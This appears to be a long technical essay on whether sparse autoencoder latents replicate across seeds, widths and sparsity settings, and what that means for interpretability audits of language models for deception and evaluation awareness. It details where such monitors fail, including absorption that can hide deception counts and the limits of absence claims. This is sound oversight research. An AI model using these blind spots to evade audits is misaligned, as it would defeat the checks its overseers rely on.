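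These averages are weak grounds for dismissing a particular latent. The team measured effects on ordinary web text, which may seldom activate a latent for, say, recognising a test. In this data, latents that activate rarely also tend to be less stable, so those of most interest to a safety audit may well be among the least likely to reappear with a new seed.

A convincing explanation also doesn't establish that a latent will replicate across seeds. Paulo and Belrose describe a latent that fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The explanation predicted the latent's activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1, but the latent's assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on something else. Latents that appeared in more runs had better explanations on average, but many that appeared in only one run were also easy to interpret.

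Gerasimov and colleagues propose a reason why a latent can fail to return even though the model does represent something there. Several properties may share a small region of the activation space, and the SAE may have many equally good ways to divide that region into latents. Suppose one run learns three directions along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another run learns

$$b_1=\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\quad b_2=\tfrac13(-1,2,2),\quad b_3=\tfrac13(2,-1,2).$$

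These are also unit vectors at right angles, and they span the same space. But the largest cosine between any latent in one run and any latent in the other is 2/3, so at a threshold of 0.7 no latent has a match in the other run.

In a synthetic version with known answers, the data contained 100 true directions in a 32-dimensional space, 80 of them unrestricted and 20 confined to a shared plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the learned block as a whole overlapped across seeds more than chance would predict.

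GPT-2 shows a similar pattern. The directions of its unstable latents spread over fewer dimensions than those of its stable latents, and the main directions of that spread in one run described the unstable latents of other runs about as well as their own. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one dictionary worked nearly as well in another. Gerasimov and colleagues say this shows one possible mechanism and doesn't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

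This result helps an audit less than it may appear to. The shared region in GPT-2 has an effective size of roughly 450 to 500 dimensions out of 768. A random subspace of 475 dimensions would contain about 62% of the squared length of an average direction, so an auditor learns very little about a latent from knowing that it lies in the region. A developer whose latent does not reappear in other runs could reasonably look for a much smaller group of latents that span the same few dimensions in every run, and repeat the ablation or steering on that group. The finding would then apply to the group, and the developer would have to drop the original latent's label.

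### How many retrainings a rule needs

Suppose every one of $N$ retrained dictionaries contains a match. If the reappearance probability were $p$, that would happen with probability $p^N$. The 95% lower bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p^N = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/N}.$$

If one dictionary lacks a match, the bound solves $p^N + N p^{N-1}(1-p) = 0.05$ instead.

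| Retrained dictionaries | Lower bound if all contain a match | Lower bound if all but one do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 59 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

A latent that reappears in all five of five retrainings could still be missing from almost half of all future dictionaries. To support the claim that it reappears at least 95% of the time, a developer needs 59 retrainings with no failures, or 93 with one.

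The run in which the auditor found the latent doesn't count, because the latent was certain to be there. A developer who trains five dictionaries and picks a latent from one of them therefore has four retrainings, and the best possible bound is 0.47. Any other run that influenced the choice doesn't count either. If a team trains ten dictionaries, looks for latents that occur in all of them and builds its finding on one of those latents, it needs new runs to test the finding.

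A finding that rests on several latents needs more runs than one that rests on a single latent. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, singled out four. A simple way to get 95% confidence in all four at once is to divide the 5% error rate by four. After ten retrainings that all reproduce a latent, this reduces the lower bound on its replication rate from 0.74 to 0.65.

Far fewer retrained dictionaries are enough to catch the least stable latents. A latent with a reappearance probability of 0.05 has a 1 in 400 chance of appearing in both of two retrained dictionaries. But a latent with a reappearance probability of 0.5 has a 1 in 4 chance of passing the same test, and such latents aren't rare. Gerasimov and colleagues report that nearly 40% of the latents in their main setting fall between unstable and stable.

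Computing time limits how many retrainings a standard can require. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, for each of their dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B. At that rate, ten retrainings take five days on a single processor and 59 take about a month, which is feasible for a small model. The dictionaries that developers train on their largest models are many times wider and take their input from far larger networks, so requiring 59 retrainings would probably stop anyone from using SAEs in audits. Five to ten seems more realistic. The developer should then report the count and the bound, so that readers don't take "found in all five" to mean "always found".

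All these bounds assume that the retrainings vary everything that a future auditor would vary. For example, SAEs might always learn a certain latent from half of all possible text samples and never from the other half. A developer who happened to have a favourable sample, and who changed only the starting weights, would find the latent in 59 runs out of 59 and report a lower bound of 0.95. The true rate over new samples would be 0.5, which more runs on the same text would never reveal.

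The calculation works for any definition of a match, including passing the output test. Li recommends that studies report both how many matched pairs pass that test and how many reach a high decoder cosine. In an audit, the difference between the two numbers would show how much of the apparent replication concerns direction alone.

### Estimating stability from a single run

Retraining would take less compute if developers could tell in advance which latents were likely to return. Lim and colleagues tried to predict this from six statistics of a single dictionary: how often a latent fires, how strongly it fires, how much worse the reconstruction is without it, the size of its encoder row, its encoder bias, and how close it is to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. They trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m and labelled a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other runs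 and unstable if it had a match in neither. They then trained a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart.

AUROC measures the predictor's success as the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The predictor reached 0.869 with all six statistics, compared with 0.610 with firing frequency alone. The best single statistic was the closeness of neighbours, at 0.816.

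Latents in crowded regions returned more often than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, reasoning that a crowded region leaves an SAE more freedom to choose its directions. Crowded latents might match more often simply because the other dictionary has more latents near them, so the team compared activity on the same text. Matched latents fired together, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match showed almost no correlation. A latent that reappears under this rule is therefore usually the same latent and not just another direction from the same neighbourhood.

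The predictor transfers well between similar models and poorly otherwise. Trained on Pythia-70m, it scored 0.846 on Pythia-160m and 0.819 on Pythia-410m. On GPT-2 it scored 0.414, worse than guessing. The cause was a difference in units. One statistic varies 142 times as much in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70m, so it outweighed the others. After the team rescaled every statistic to GPT-2's own average and spread, which requires no retraining, the score rose to 0.772. Transfer also depends on the amount of training. A predictor fitted to dictionaries after 50 million tokens scored only 0.697 on the same dictionaries after a billion.

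Several choices make the task easier than the one an auditor faces. The evaluation excludes latents that matched in only one of the two other runs, which are the hardest to classify. It also excludes latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, and a latent tied to an unusual kind of misconduct could easily fire less often than that. Most of the labels rest on two comparisons, although a check with five seeds gave slightly better results. The team tested only TopK SAEs, at one layer per model.

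A developer with thirty candidate latents could still save work by using the predictor to decide which to investigate first, then retraining for the few that end up in the report. The developer would first have to check the predictor on the kind of dictionaries they use. Even an AUROC of 0.87, let alone 0.77, leaves too many errors for the predictor to replace retraining.

### Prescribing a stable recipe

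Instead of testing each latent, a standard could require a training method known to give consistent dictionaries. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2, the old ReLU design with an $L_1$ penalty left only 0.3% of latents unstable, though it reconstructed the activations less well than TopK. They also list other teams' methods, including some that order the latents and train increasingly long initial segments of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, and others that combine several SAEs into an ensemble.

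Consistency across seeds is easy to manufacture. If a developer drew one set of random directions, used it as the decoder in every run and never updated it, every latent would reappear in every retrained dictionary with a decoder cosine of exactly 1, whatever the data order or model. The reappearance probability would be 1, but it would provide no information about the model because the directions were fixed before training. The reconstruction could still look plausible, since SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained with frozen random decoders for a different purpose explained 58% of the variance in the activations.

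Something close to this has happened with archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues proposed to fix instability. Every direction in the dictionary must be a weighted average of real activation vectors. In practice, the method clusters the activations and uses the cluster centres, stacked in a matrix $C$, as reference points. The dictionary is $D = WC$, where each row of $W$ holds non-negative weights that sum to 1. Training starts with $W$ as the identity matrix, so $D$ initially equals $C$.

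Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, noticed that every run therefore begins with the same dictionary. They separated the effect of the constraint from the effect of the shared start by testing each without the other. Their score is the average cosine distance between matched latents, where 0 means identical dictionaries:

| Training method | DINOv2 (images) | Pythia-160m (text) |
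|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, separate random starts | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

An ordinary SAE that starts from the cluster centres is more consistent than the archetypal one, so the archetypal constraint isn't needed for the gain in consistency. In a separate experiment on Pythia-160m, the distance between two archetypal SAE runs with different random starts fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens of training. For ordinary TopK SAEs it fell to 0.17, so the constraint slowed the runs' convergence.

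Brzozowski and Chung use "stability" for agreement between runs at the end of training and "stabilization" for convergence from separate starting points. Only stabilization is evidence that the data shaped the result. Their experiments are small, covering one class of images (rabbits) and one layer of one language model, with no search over settings, so archetypal SAEs may do better elsewhere. The criticism of the original comparison doesn't depend on how well they do, because agreement between two runs that start with the same dictionary isn't evidence that they would have found it independently.

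They also found that agreement can look better than it is even with separate starts. Activations in many networks have a mean far from zero, so directions taken from them share a large common component. In Pythia-160m, the cluster centres had an average cosine of 0.36 with one another before the team subtracted the mean activation, and 0.002 afterwards. A matching threshold of 0.7 is much less demanding when unrelated directions already have an average cosine of 0.36.

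Other training methods are less open to the objection that runs agree because they share a starting point. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) forces the dot product of each latent's encoder row and decoder direction to equal 1, which removes some of the freedom that lets runs diverge. On Gemma 2 2B, dictionaries trained this way from different seeds were more similar to each other throughout training than ordinary dictionaries were. The constraint doesn't fix the decoder direction, so the agreement doesn't come from a shared starting point. The evidence so far is a comparison of training curves on one layer of one model.

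Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs. They merged near-duplicates, estimated how often each remaining latent reappeared, built a new dictionary from the 16,384 most frequent ones and trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens. This dictionary had far fewer unstable latents than a normal TopK dictionary and reconstructed the activations about as well. Even this brief training made some of the selected latents less reproducible, which suggests that reconstruction benefits from directions that vary between seeds.

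A pooled dictionary is useful in an audit because the developer knows, before anyone looks for a finding, roughly how often each latent reappears. However, keeping only the latents that reappear most often adds gaps to the dictionary, which makes absence claims even weaker.

Researchers disagree about which basic SAE designs are stable. Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs more dependent on the seed than ReLU ones, while Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent in the settings they chose. Differences in the share of latents that never fire may explain part of the conflict. A standard that required one recipe now would choose an answer before researchers have resolved the question. It would also give developers a reason to prefer methods that restrict the dictionary over methods that describe the model well.

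A more defensible rule would let the developer choose the training method but regulate the stability test. Each retraining would start from a different random dictionary, and the developer would report the distance between runs before and after training. If the runs shared a starting dictionary, the distance before training would be zero. If the method needs a shared starting point computed from data, as archetypal SAEs do, the developer would recompute it from a new sample of text for every run.

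## Replication across dictionary widths and sparsity settings

Retraining with new seeds keeps the width and L0 fixed, but the developer chose both, and neither is a property of the audited model. A finding that appears at only one width and L0 may reflect those settings as much as the model. To check, the auditor can train dictionaries with other settings and look for the latent again. The auditor can't simply reuse the matching rule from the seed test, because a sound latent can disappear when the settings change and a defective one can pass.

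### Splitting

When a dictionary gets wider, several narrow latents often replace one broad latent. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) searched Gemma Scope for latents that mark the first letter of a word. In one dictionary with about 16,000 latents, they found two for the letter L, one that fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L". This kind of splitting does little harm, because both latents are easy to find and their labels are correct.

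A one-to-one rule can still report a failure. Suvorikova and colleagues analyse an idealized split in which a broad latent fires with strength $z$, and each narrow latent fires with the same strength and direction but only on its own part of the inputs. Let $m$ be the broad latent's energy (its average squared activation) and $m_i$ the part of that energy that falls on narrow latent $i$'s inputs. The average product of the two activations is $m_i$, so their co-activation is

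$$\rho = \frac{m_i}{\sqrt{m}\,\sqrt{m_i}} = \sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}} .$$

When a broad latent splits into four equal narrow ones, each has a co-activation of $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$ with the broad latent. At a threshold of 0.7, all four fail, and the auditor reports that the broad latent did not replicate, even though the four together reproduce its activation $z$ on every input. An equal two-way split just passes, at 0.71, and an equal three-way split fails, at 0.58.

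A rule based on direction has the opposite flaw. All the decoder cosines in this model are 1, so the rule counts each narrow latent as a full match even though it covers only a quarter of the broad latent's energy. The layer error is correctly 0.75 for each pair, and it falls to 0 when the auditor compares the broad latent with the sum of all four narrow latents.

### Absorption

Absorption also involves a general and a specific latent, but the general one fails to fire on some tokens it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found a latent in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B that seems to mean "starts with S". It fires on most such tokens but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount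 of that direction. Ablating it strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". Ablation no longer had a significant effect when the team first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent.

Training favors this arrangement. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are directions at right angles, each present with strength 1. Two latents give an $L_1$ penalty of 2 and use two of the active latents that TopK allows. A single latent along the diagonal reconstructs the same vector with strength $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, and uses only one. The general latent can then stay inactive whenever the specific one fires, without worsening the reconstruction.

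The usual co-activation threshold of 0.7 is too lenient for absorption. In Suvorikova and colleagues' model, a general latent that loses a fraction $\varphi$ of its energy to a more specific one has a co-activation of $\sqrt{1-\varphi}$ with its intact counterpart, so it passes until $\varphi$ exceeds 0.51. Yet the same threshold rejects a harmless four-way split. The layer error equals $\varphi$ in this model, so a bound of 0.25 on that error would catch losses of more than a quarter of the latent's energy.

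To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a token's first letter from the activations. They took tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which every latent for that letter failed to activate. If ablation showed that one other latent had a far larger effect than the rest, and that latent's direction aligned at least slightly with the probe's, they counted the token as a case of absorption. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens the probe classified correctly.

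Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate rose with width and with sparsity. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, since it excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent fires weakly. The measurement also relies on the first letters of words, which anyone can label perfectly. Nobody has such labels for deception, so it is unknown how far these rates apply to the concepts that matter in a safety audit.

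### Hedging

A developer could avoid some absorption with a narrower dictionary, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features. This happens because representing two features imperfectly can give a lower error than representing one perfectly.

Their smallest case has one latent and two model features at right angles, $f_1$ and $f_2$. The first appears alone on 20% of inputs, both appear on 5%, and $f_2$ never appears without $f_1$. If the latent points at an angle $\theta$ from $f_1$ towards $f_2$, and one ignores bias terms, the average squared error is

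$$0.2\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1-\sin 2\theta).$$

A latent that represents $f_1$ alone has $\theta=0$ and an error of 0.05. The error is lowest, at 0.038, when $\tan 2\theta = 0.5$, which gives a $\theta$ of about 13 degrees. The best latent therefore contains about a quarter as much of $f_2$ as of $f_1$, and the trained SAE learned roughly the same mixture. If the two features tend to exclude each other, the latent contains a negative amount of $f_2$ instead.

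The same thing happens in language models. The team trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on Gemma-2-2B, added one latent and continued training. The new latent fired on references to style sheets in web pages. Among the existing latents, one for "rel", an HTML attribute used to link style sheets and other files, lost the most of the new latent's direction. It had partly stood in for the missing latent until then.

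To measure hedging more broadly, researchers added 64 latents to SAEs of different widths and recorded how far the existing directions moved along the new ones, beyond what random directions would give. Hedging was much stronger at widths of 4,096 and below, but was still present at 65,536. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but worsens absorption, so no width avoids both problems.

### Stitching dictionaries together

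Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a wide dictionary contains new information or only finer versions of the latents in a narrow one. Their method, SAE stitching, inserts a latent from the wide dictionary into the narrow one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent is novel because it carries information the narrow dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information already in the narrow dictionary and should replace its counterparts there.

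Testing every combination would take too much compute, so the team sorted the wider dictionary's latents by their highest decoder cosine similarity with any latent in the narrow dictionary. Latents below a threshold counted as novel. The team linked each of the others to every similar latent in the narrow dictionary, then swapped each connected group as a unit. They moved gradually from 768 to 12,288 latents on GPT-2, and the error fell on average both when they added novel latents and when they swapped groups. They chose the thresholds, 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope, after exploring the data, so the usual 0.7 doesn't automatically transfer between models.

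In a comparison of dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents, the wider one had 657 latents with no close counterpart in the narrower one. One of these fires on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the narrower dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On inputs where this latent fires, the narrower dictionary's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the wider one's rises from 2.23 to 2.52. A missing counterpart in a narrow dictionary is therefore weak evidence against a finding, since the dictionary may be too small to include that latent.

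Wide dictionaries also merge several features into one latent. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A narrow dictionary can use six latents, with two active for a blue square. A wide one can use nine, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. This is sparser, but the "blue square" latent only combines two features that the narrow dictionary already represents. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and described each original direction with about four of them. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E.

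The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions, leaving 45% unexplained. A language model given only the labels of the parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled latents from an ordinary SAE of similar width. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a unique and complete list of basic units, and that researchers should choose the width to suit the task. This advice is sensible for research, but in an audit it gives the developer another choice that can affect the result.

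### Too low an L0

The L0 matters at least as much. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built synthetic data from 50 known features, with 11 active on an average input, and trained SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 or 18. The SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. The one with an L0 of 18 still learned many of them correctly, but every latent in the one with an L0 of 5 mixed correlated features.

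Reconstruction error doesn't reveal this fault. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while a dictionary built from the true features had 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when the L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it regardless of the starting weights. Replicating across seeds can't detect the fault, because training pushes every run towards mixed latents.

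An auditor can look for mixed latents in the decoder, where they point in more similar directions than clean latents do because they share components. In the synthetic data, the average absolute cosine between all pairs of latents was lowest at the true L0. In dictionaries with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this average rose sharply once the L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of latents also worked best as classifiers at around that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

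Writing an L0 of 200 into a standard would be premature. The curve for one Gemma layer was nearly flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. The best L0 also depends on the task. In the first-letter experiments on the same model, the cleanest latents came from SAEs with an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. A single value may not suit every latent either, since some latents appeared cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others appeared more mixed.

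### Matryoshka SAEs

One response is to build several widths into a single SAE. A Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct the activation from its first few latents alone, then from a larger initial segment, and so on up to the full dictionary. This pushes general concepts into the early latents. It also penalizes an early latent for failing to fire where its concept is present, because the smallest segment can't rely on a more specific latent further along. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that absorption generally worsened with width on SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, and that Matryoshka SAEs were the exception.

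The early segments of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow SAEs, so they are subject to hedging. Absorption subtracts the specific feature from the general latent's encoder and hedging adds it, so Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tried to balance the two. In a synthetic example, giving the inner segment a quarter of the outer one's weight made them nearly cancel. On Gemma-2-2B, giving each segment three quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved several scores over both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs, but neither fault disappeared. Chanin and colleagues also show that one setting can't always balance every latent.

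Matryoshka training doesn't remove the dependence on sparsity settings. *HiPACE* (2026) considers a general feature with several specific features beneath it, where omitting one specific feature adds $\alpha^2$ to the reconstruction error. If a Matryoshka SAE has already learned the general feature, it activates a specific latent only when the sparsity penalty for one more active latent is below $\alpha^2$. With a stronger penalty, the SAE keeps the general latent but loses the specific detail. This argument assumes that the first latent aligns with the general feature, which the training loss alone does not guarantee. The design also doesn't ensure that the same latents return across runs or sparsity levels, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out. A developer who uses a Matryoshka SAE should therefore face the same replication test as any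 other developer.

### Replicating a group of latents

A workable requirement is that the finding must survive at the level of a group. For each new dictionary, the developer names a set $K$ of latents that together do the work of a set $J$ in the original, and reports how well the two sets' contributions agree:

$$\text{group error} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert \sum_{k\in K} h_k d_k - \sum_{j\in J} h_j d_j \bigr\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert \sum_{j\in J} h_j d_j \bigr\rVert^2} .$$

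This extends the layer error from pairs to groups. In the four-way split, $J$ holds the broad latent, $K$ holds the four narrow ones, and the error is 0. With absorption, the error is 0 only if $J$ also includes the specific latent. The "starts with S" and "short" latents in one dictionary add up to the same vector as two latents in the other: a "starts with S" latent that doesn't fire on "short", and a "short" latent that also carries the "starts with S" direction. "Starts with S" alone has no exact counterpart.

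Leask and colleagues' connected groups are a good starting point for this mapping, but a cosine threshold can miss absorption. The "short" latent had a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, far below both of their thresholds. The developer should also examine inputs where the original latent fires and the proposed group doesn't, and use ablation to find out which latent carries the concept on those inputs.

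Matching a latent to a group of latents, rather than to a single one, makes spurious matches easier to find. In the 2,304-dimensional activation space of Gemma-2-2B, for example, a combination of 2,304 linearly independent latents can produce any direction. A standard should cap the size of the group and require the developer to choose the group on one set of texts and measure its error on another. It should also require the developer to repeat the search for a decoy, such as the original latent with its activations shuffled across tokens. If the search finds an equally good group for the decoy, the original match is not evidence of replication.

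The test texts also have to resemble those in the claim. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, put up to five adjectives in front of a noun and recorded which latents remained active on the noun. On synthetic data, sufficiently wide SAEs behaved as if "yellow shovel" kept the latents for "shovel" and added some for "yellow". In a small Gemma 3 model, however, the active latents changed far more than the meaning did. The cause may be the model rather than the SAE, because the model may represent a shovel differently after an adjective. Either way, a group of latents that the developer chose on short, plain prompts may not activate together on the long transcripts of an audit.

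The evidence doesn't establish an exact range of settings to test. A reasonable minimum would be four new dictionaries: one a quarter as wide as the original, one four times as wide, one with half the original's L0 and one with double. If all four have an L0 below the point where the decoder cosines start to rise, the developer should add one above it. Each dictionary should start from a new seed. The report would list the width, L0, group members and group error for every dictionary, and someone would read the texts that activate each group to check that its label still fits.

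Four successes would show only that the finding holds over the stated range. They would not give the probability that it reappears, because the settings aren't chosen at random. If only the narrowest dictionary lacks a matching group, the developer can check whether its reconstruction error rises on the inputs where the original latent fires, as it did for "make sure". A failure at the higher L0 is more serious, because it suggests that the original latent was a mixture.

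### Why absorption matters most for counts and absence claims

Hedging and absorption affect some kinds of claims more than others. Hedging mixes other features into a latent's direction, so steering with that latent also pushes the model along those features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this helps explain why steering with SAEs often works poorly. Absorption, in its simplest form, leaves the general latent's direction correct but stops it from firing on some inputs where its concept is present. Steering with the latent at every token still works, and its firing is still evidence that the concept is present. Ablation is less reliable, because removing the general latent has no effect on inputs where a specific latent fires in its place.

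The main problem is that a latent may not fire when its feature is present. In a synthetic example from *A is for Absorption*, a general feature was present on 25% of inputs, and a specific feature accompanied it on 5% of inputs. The general latent fired only when the specific feature was absent, so it fired on 20% of inputs. An auditor who counted its activations would miss a fifth of the general feature's occurrences. If the specific feature were present in every test case, the count would be zero.

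The error also changes with the mix of inputs, which distorts comparisons between models. Suppose that 100 transcripts from an early snapshot involve deception and 10 of those involve faked test results. If a latent for faked results has absorbed the general deception latent in those 10, the general latent fires on only 90. If a later snapshot also produces 100 deceptive transcripts, but 60 involve faked results, the count drops to 40. The developer could then report that deception had fallen by more than half, even though its frequency hadn't changed.

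The usual way of labelling latents won't reveal this. Reading the texts that activate a latent most strongly shows whether it fires for the right reason, but not whether it fails to fire when it should. Reviewing flagged transcripts later doesn't help either, because the missed cases were never flagged. Anyone who reports a count or an absence should therefore measure it with the whole group of latents, at several widths and L0 values, and report how many known examples of the concept the group missed. For an absence claim, these examples have to include specific variants of the behaviour, since those are most likely to have a latent of their own.

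## Agreement across interpretability methods

Retraining a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a new seed, width or sparsity setting does not remove a fault that all SAEs share. An audit standard could therefore also require support from a second method. That method adds evidence only if its result could have contradicted the finding, so the developer would write down in advance which result would count against it.

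### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires, since two traits can appear related only because the same questionnaire measured both. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and comparing all the correlations, a design they called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Convergent evidence is a high correlation between two methods' measurements of the same trait. Discriminant evidence requires that correlation to be higher than the correlations between different traits, even when a single method measured both.

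An auditor can use this design with concepts in place of traits. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the directions it steered in Claude Sonnet 4.5 mixed evaluation awareness with something closer to ethics. Suppose an auditor scores the same prompts for both concepts, once with SAE latents and once with linear probes. These correlations are invented:

| Correlation between | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
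| SAE and probe, both for "this is a test" | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| SAE and probe, both for "this is unethical" | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| "Test" and "unethical", both from the SAE | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| "Test" and "unethical", both from probes | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| "Test" from the SAE, "unethical" from the probe | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| "Unethical" from the SAE, "test" from the probe | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The convergent evidence in the first two rows is the same in both cases. In case B, however, the SAE's "test" latent tracks the ethics probe almost as well as it tracks the test probe, which an auditor who computed only the first row would miss. Both methods may be responding to something broader, such as any prompt that looks contrived.

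The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of methods. Anthropic's honeypots were all tests and all offered a chance to misbehave, so no method could separate the two concepts on those prompts alone. The auditor needs both tests and ordinary requests, each with and without an ethical problem.

### What the second method shares with the SAE

| Second method | What it shares with the SAE | What it could contradict |
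|---|---|---|
| SAE of another architecture | Activations, texts, reconstruction goal, linear decoder | A result that depends on one activation rule |
| Transcoder (predicts a component's output from its input) or crosscoder (one dictionary for several layers or models) | Usually the texts, the sparsity and the linear decoder | A result confined to one point in the network |
| Supervised probe | Activations, usually a linear boundary | The claim that the activations separate known examples of the concept |
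| Steering with the latent | The latent's direction | The claim that the direction affects behaviour, though not its label |
| Natural language autoencoder (NLA) | Activations, reconstruction goal | The label, or the claim that the concept is absent |
| Behavioural test | Only the prompts | A prediction about what the model will do |

Agreement counts for less when two methods can make the same mistake. Suppose each method reports a concept in 80% of cases where the model represents it and in 20% of cases where it doesn't, and the auditor starts with a 20% probability that the concept is there. One positive report raises this to 50%. Now let the second method repeat the first one's verdict with probability $s$ and otherwise err independently. Two positive reports then favour the concept by a factor of

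$$\frac{0.8\,s + 0.64\,(1-s)}{0.2\,s + 0.04\,(1-s)} .$$

If the methods are independent, the factor is 16 and the auditor's final probability is 80%. If $s$ is one half, the factor is 6 and the probability is 60%. If the second method always copies the first, the factor is 4 and the probability is 50%. Even partial dependence can therefore remove most of the benefit of using a second method.

Interpretability methods can depend on each other because they share training texts or activations. If a concept is rare in the training texts, an SAE and a transcoder may both lack a latent for it. If a layer doesn't carry the concept, every method that reads that layer will give misleading results. A developer can also create dependence by accident. If a probe's positive examples are the texts that activate a latent, the probe will learn to reproduce that latent, and agreement between them provides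 no independent evidence. A probe is a useful check if its labelled examples come from another source.

### Assumptions built into each architecture

Two SAE architectures can disagree, or fail together, because of their built-in assumptions about the shape of concepts. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, derive these assumptions from a latent's receptive field, the set of activation vectors on which it fires. For a ReLU or JumpReLU latent, this is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Such a latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. TopK latents compete with one another, so their receptive fields are more flexible and suit concepts at different angles. But TopK activates a fixed number of latents, which suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

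For example, suppose activations have two entries and three concepts sit at $(1,0)$, $(3,0)$ and $(-3,0)$. The first lies between the other two, so any half-plane that contains it also contains at least one of them, and no ReLU latent can fire on the first concept alone. Separating by angle doesn't help, since $(1,0)$ and $(3,0)$ point the same way. A latent along that direction would fire three times as strongly on the second concept as on the first, but a label that ignores activation strength would cover both.

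Hindupur and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial clusters of points. ReLU and JumpReLU latents isolated an easily separable cluster perfectly. On a cluster that no flat boundary could separate, they reached an F1 score of at most 0.5. F1 combines misses and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1. In another experiment, five clusters occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when the number of active latents exceeded that cluster's dimension.

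The team also built an alternative, SpaDE, whose latents respond to the distance between an activation and learned reference points. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster, and on DINOv2 activations for ten classes of images it had the most class-specific latents of the four designs. SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts, so Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that it is the best SAE in general. Their experiments use mutually exclusive concepts, whereas a passage of text usually involves many at once. The only language model they tested was a small one trained on an artificial grammar.

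In an audit, agreement between a ReLU and a JumpReLU SAE is weak support for a finding, because both assume that a half-space can isolate each concept. Agreement between either of them and a TopK SAE is somewhat stronger support. But all three treat concepts as directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts this assumption with treating concepts as points and rebuilding each activation as a weighted average of those points. If a TopK SAE finds a concept and a ReLU SAE doesn't, the finding may be wrong, or the concept may have a shape that a single ReLU latent can't isolate.

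### How Anthropic checked its readings of Claude Opus 4.6

NLAs avoid some of these assumptions, since a description in words isn't limited to a fixed dictionary and could in principle capture information that no single direction carries. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions often make false claims about the text the model is reading, usually getting the theme right and the details wrong. The team therefore checked its readings of Claude Opus 4.6 by other means, some much stronger than others.

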